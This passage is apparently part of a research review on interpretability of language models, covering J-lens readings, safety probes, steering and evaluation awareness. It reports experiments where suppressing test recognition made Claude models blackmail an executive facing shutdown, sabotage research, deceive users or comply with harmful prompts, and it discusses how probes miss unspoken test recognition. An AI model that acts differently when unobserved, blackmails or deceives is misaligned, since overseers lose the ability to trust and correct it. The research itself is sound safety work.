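Nanda considers the core claims replicated and says the failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. The replication did not include the experiments on naming a language while continuing a passage or on character counts. It therefore supports the claim that J-lens vectors can affect reports and some answers, but does not test whether routine writing depends on something else.

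The result on two-step questions matters because Nanda offers another explanation for successful swaps. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, and its representation of "Paris" is roughly the sum of a direction for Frenchness and a direction for capital cities. The model could get Frenchness from "champagne" and "capital city" from the question at the same time, and add the two. Replacing "France" with "China" would then turn "Paris" into "Beijing", even though the model never took the expected steps of identifying France and then recalling its capital.

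If this were right, swapping "France" for "China" would indirectly swap the answers, so both kinds of swap should work at about the same layers. In Claude, swaps of the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude. In Qwen, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective for some of the questions Nanda examined. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many pairs like France and Paris. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, Qwen's factual answers are poor evidence that it uses J-lens vectors as steps in its reasoning.

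What a J-lens can show depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokens include whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda found that some of these, such as 什么意思 ("what does it mean"), appeared in the J-lens readings on ambiguous sentences. In a few hand-picked examples, steering against these phrases made the model less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay, but ablating them had little effect. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same idea, but a J-lens could not show it as a single token.

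### A collection of representations or one system

Anthropic's title calls the J-space a global workspace, after a theory of consciousness, though the study takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, writing for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research, separate three claims that this name could imply:

- **Privileged set.** Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
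- **Privileged stream.** These representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and how it affects the rest of the network.
- **Global workspace.** The stream also has the structure that the theory describes, in which it connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set and suggestive evidence for a stream. The distinction affects how far researchers can generalize from one successful intervention. If shared mechanisms carry all the reportable representations, a vector that changes one kind of reasoning should usually change others, but if different mechanisms happen to use directions that the J-lens can find, researchers need to test each task separately. So far, the same kind of swap has worked almost every time for facts about countries and never for relations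 between numbers.

Some of the evidence for a stream comes from the model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues found that multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. They also identified the 1% of attention heads in those layers that copy J-lens vectors between positions most strongly and faithfully. Ablating these heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an implanted concept from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, the ablation changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for randomly chosen heads. This is further evidence that reporting a concept depends on components that routine text mostly doesn't need.

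Butlin and colleagues are not convinced that this machinery forms a single system. A search for directions with large effects on later words will tend to find ones that many components amplify, even if those components work independently. The attention heads' scores are also averages, so each head might carry only some of the vectors, or carry them imperfectly.

Reportable concepts also seem to compete for space, as expected in a single system with limited capacity. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present in the J-lens readings at any point. They also told the model to think about a concept and solve an arithmetic problem while copying a sentence. At tokens where either the concept or the arithmetic was present, the other was present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% for a control that paired readings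 from separate prompts. But two unrelated concepts shared tokens about as often as their control predicted. Butlin and colleagues add that the true capacity is hard to measure with a lens that misses concepts without a single-token name.

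## What this means for safety probes and steering

AI developers use probes and similar methods to look for deception, harmful requests and signs that a model has recognised a test. A probe may read a different representation from the one that drives the behaviour a developer is concerned about. How much this matters depends on whether the developer wants to detect the behaviour, change it or explain it.

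### Detecting a behaviour and explaining it

A detector can use any representation that reliably correlates with what it is meant to detect, even if that representation does not drive the model's behaviour. Latent Guard, for example, detected many harmful requests that Qwen2 went on to accept.

Steering requires a direction that later layers respond to, but explaining a model's behaviour requires more evidence. To say that a model behaved well because it recognised a test, a researcher has to show that it recognised the test on that occasion and would have behaved differently otherwise. Successful steering doesn't establish this, partly because directions for different concepts can have the same effect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want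 to hear) made it recognise tests more often, and features related to scheming had a similar effect. A researcher who had tried only one of these concepts might have concluded that it alone was responsible.

A correlate can also stop predicting a behaviour while still measuring the concept well. In the toy model with two copies of a concept, the probe reads c almost perfectly from the copy that does not affect the output, and its reading matches the output 84% of the time. If further training reverses the output, so that it is −1 whenever x₂ is positive, the probe still reads c equally well but matches the output only 16% of the time. Testing the probe on labelled examples of c would not reveal this change, so the developer also has to test it against the model's behaviour.

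Further training can also move the direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked a direction representing the concept of being tested as two Olmo 3 models were trained. After the first round of fine-tuning, its cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. Later rounds hardly moved it, but steering the larger model along it had a stronger effect after the last round than after either of the two before. A probe therefore needs to be rechecked after further training, even if its direction looks stable.

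Using a probe in a new setting is just as risky, especially if the probe relies on a confound that is absent there. For example, the factuality readings reversed during role-play.

### Reading whether a model has recognised a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Developers usually measure whether a model recognises tests by counting how often it mentions them in its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without prompting, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

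Heidari and colleagues looked for signs that six open-weight models recognised tests without saying so. They subtracted activations on prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" from activations on matching prompts about a real user. At the best layer, the resulting direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 70% in every model. But the direction barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and random directions did better in four of the six models.

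Steering along the same direction did make models mention tests, raising their average score by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The low correlation is less surprising given that all these prompts came from one benchmark and at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0, which left little variation to predict. The steering vectors were also very long, up to the length of an average activation.

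Donnelly and colleagues tried to get a better label for when a model recognises a test by training a model to provide one. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep adding the symbol. When the prompt said the conversation was not a test, the model added the symbol to fewer than 1% of its answers.

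The researchers tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They found one of their directions using the same method as Heidari and colleagues. The table compares how well this direction predicted the symbol from activations just before the model began reasoning with how much steering along it changed how often the symbol appeared. The last two rows cover datasets for studying how models recognise tests.

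| Prompts | Predicting the symbol (AUROC) | Symbol rate, no steering | Steering towards "test" | Steering towards "real use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' messages) | 47.7% | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 93.1% | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |
| EvalAwareBench | 49.4% | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 44.3% | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |

On three of the four sets, the direction predicted the symbol no better than guessing, but steering with it had a large effect on the symbol. The high score on the puzzles is an accident of wording, because each puzzle prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 97.3%. A direction can therefore be good for steering and useless as a detector, which is the opposite of what probes usually show. The comparison is not exact, since the experiment steered six layers at once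 but read one at a time.

Other readings did somewhat better. The median AUROC across the four sets was 66.1% for the best probe, 71.7% for the best J-lens reading, and 63.2% for a language model trained to answer questions about activations. These scores may understate what the methods can do, because the researchers built every reading on the original model and applied it to the fine-tuned one. The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to multiple-choice exam questions but only 5.0% of answers to harmful requests from a safety benchmark, so it seems to mark exam-like questions more than tests in general.

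Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test transcripts than for real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But the descriptions sometimes include invented details, and nobody can check them against what the original model recognised. The describing model might also infer a test from other information in the activation, such as a fictional company and an opportunity for blackmail, even if the original model had not.

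In April 2026, Anthropic used this method on Claude Mythos Preview. It found signs that the model recognised it was being tested, mostly without saying so, in 7.6% of its turns in simulated safety audits and about 0.3% of its turns in internal coding sessions. A difference-in-means probe for the same concept agreed only weakly with the descriptions. Either the probe or the descriptions might be useful for flagging transcripts to inspect, but the disagreement makes it hard to treat one of them as the model's representation of being tested.

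### What happens when developers suppress recognition

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's safety tests, describes an experiment to find out whether the model behaved better because it recognised tests. The researchers steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from differences between paired prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

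A later experiment, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used the J-lens on the same model. Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant whose emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The researchers ablated the J-lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark".

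| Test of Sonnet 4.5 | Mentioned a test, no intervention | Misconduct, no intervention | Misconduct after suppressing recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chances to misbehave unobserved | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Blackmail (J-lens ablation) | 71% | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

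In the first test, steering against ten random features caused no misconduct and reduced mentions of testing less than suppressing recognition did, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. Sonnet 4.5's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering, so suppressing recognition did not make Sonnet 4.5 worse than the older model. The financial-crimes test had the fewest mentions of testing before steering, so there may have been little recognition to suppress.

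All 14 vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less in the first test, but only some led to misconduct. Anthropic suggests that the model may use some features to talk about a test and others to recognise it. This would be a good example of separate representations, but 100 scenarios are too few to show it. A vector that caused misconduct in 1% of scenarios would have more than a one-in-three chance of causing none in 100.

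The features may also represent something broader than the concept of being tested. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature could make a model less suspicious in general, which might lead it to follow harmful instructions whether or not it recognises a test. When the researchers suppressed this feature in longer simulated audits, the extra misconduct was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, which fits this explanation.

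To check whether the features matter without steering, the researchers sampled 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance. Recognising a test may therefore contribute to good behaviour on these tests, but the features explain little of the difference between good and bad replies.

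In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda raises a different objection to the blackmail experiment. Ablating J-lens vectors for words like "fake" may only stop the model from writing those words. Since a model's written reasoning affects what it does next, leaving out "this is a test" could change its behaviour even if its internal recognition of the test is intact. This explanation would predict the observed fall in mentions of testing, from 71% to 3%.

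Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test. About 52 of the 180 original runs did not mention one. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce the blackmail rate seen after the ablation, about 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail in those 52 runs would be only 2%. But the runs came from six prompts, and those that didn't mention a test may have differed in other ways. A better control would block mentions of a test in the output without changing the activations.

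Anthropic steered an early version of Claude Mythos Preview against three vectors, one each for recognising tests, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Cooperation with people trying to misuse the model rose most. Deception of users and compliance with harmful system prompts rose less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Steering had limited effects on power-seeking and self-preservation. The steered model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering.

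In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5. The model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but its recognition of tests had shown only modest effects on its behaviour. Results from outside the company are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar edits had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. The size of the effect seems to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a developer can't assume that results for one kind of misconduct apply to others.

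### Checking whether a direction is necessary

A 2026 proposal would add an ablation test to the usual checks on safety probes. Researchers often accept a direction if it detects a behaviour and steering along it changes the behaviour. The proposal also requires that removing the direction reduce the behaviour, since a strong push can work along a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Its author compared the difference in means with a trained linear probe:

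| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference in means | Ablating the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 percentage points | Reduced it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Did not reduce it | Did not reduce it at three of four training checkpoints |

According to the proposal, the difference in means can fail because the two sets of examples also differ in incidental features, such as formality or length. To remove these features, the author found the main direction along which examples of the same class varied, removed it from the activations and recalculated the difference. In Gemma 2, ablating the corrected refusal direction lowered refusals by 17 points.

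If the original and corrected differences have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the full procedure uses the original. Otherwise, it uses the corrected one. It then ablates the chosen direction at every token and raises an alarm unless the behaviour clearly decreases. According to the author, the procedure found a working direction in all 17 cases where one existed and raised an alarm in the other five.

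That perfect record is weak evidence. The procedure ends with the same ablation test used to judge whether a direction works, so its alarms are correct almost by definition. The author also chose the 0.80 threshold using the same 22 cases, which cover only two behaviours. The author says every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 91%, but the difference-in-means direction for Mistral scored 49%. That direction could not detect refusal, so its failure does not show that a direction can detect a behaviour without controlling it.

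Like any ablation, the test can also miss a direction that matters if later layers compensate for its removal, as the author acknowledges, or make a whole direction seem important when only part of it is, as in the toy model.

It is still worth checking whether a direction affects a model's output before relying on it to control the model or explain its behaviour. A probe that fails this check may still detect the concept well. A developer who needs one direction for both detection and control could train a probe on only the directions that affect the output, as Shafran and Geva did.

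### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a behaviour depends on the same representations that a model uses to report its thoughts, training the reports should change the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training, using Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They had the model start 10,000 tasks and cut each one off at a random turn.
2. At the cut, they inserted a question asking the model to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
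3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. The training did not reward or penalise anything the model had done in the task.

Two benchmarks then measured the model's honesty without interrupting it. In one, an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one, and the model had to continue from there by writing a progress summary. In the other, a system prompt gave the model a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. Another language model scored each reply from 0, for openly disclosing the deception, to 1, for promoting it.

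The researchers also used the J-lens to find words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, and ablated those words' vectors in both the original and the trained model.

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained model | Original model, ablated | Trained model, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

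Training made the model much more honest on both benchmarks. On the fabricated bug, ablation removed most of the improvement, narrowing the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03. On the hidden instruction, ablation narrowed the gap only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement survived and must depend on something ablation didn't remove. The trained model's deception score did rise from 0.05 to 0.23, but this overstates the lost improvement because ablation also made the original model more deceptive.

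Nanda considers the result impressive but not much evidence for the J-lens account in particular, since other theories of how language models work could also have suggested the method. For example, practice in writing about honesty might make a model more honest in general. The ablation is more specific evidence, but it faces the same objection as the blackmail experiment. The ablated vectors included those for words such as "honestly", "truth" and "transparent", and a model that is less able to produce such words may also be less able to admit a deception.

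Both benchmarks also measure honesty through what the model writes. In the first, the fabrication has already happened, and the benchmark measures only whether the model admits it. The results show that training one kind of statement can improve another, but not that it would stop a model from fabricating the bug. Testing that would require letting the trained model search for bugs itself and counting how often it invented one.
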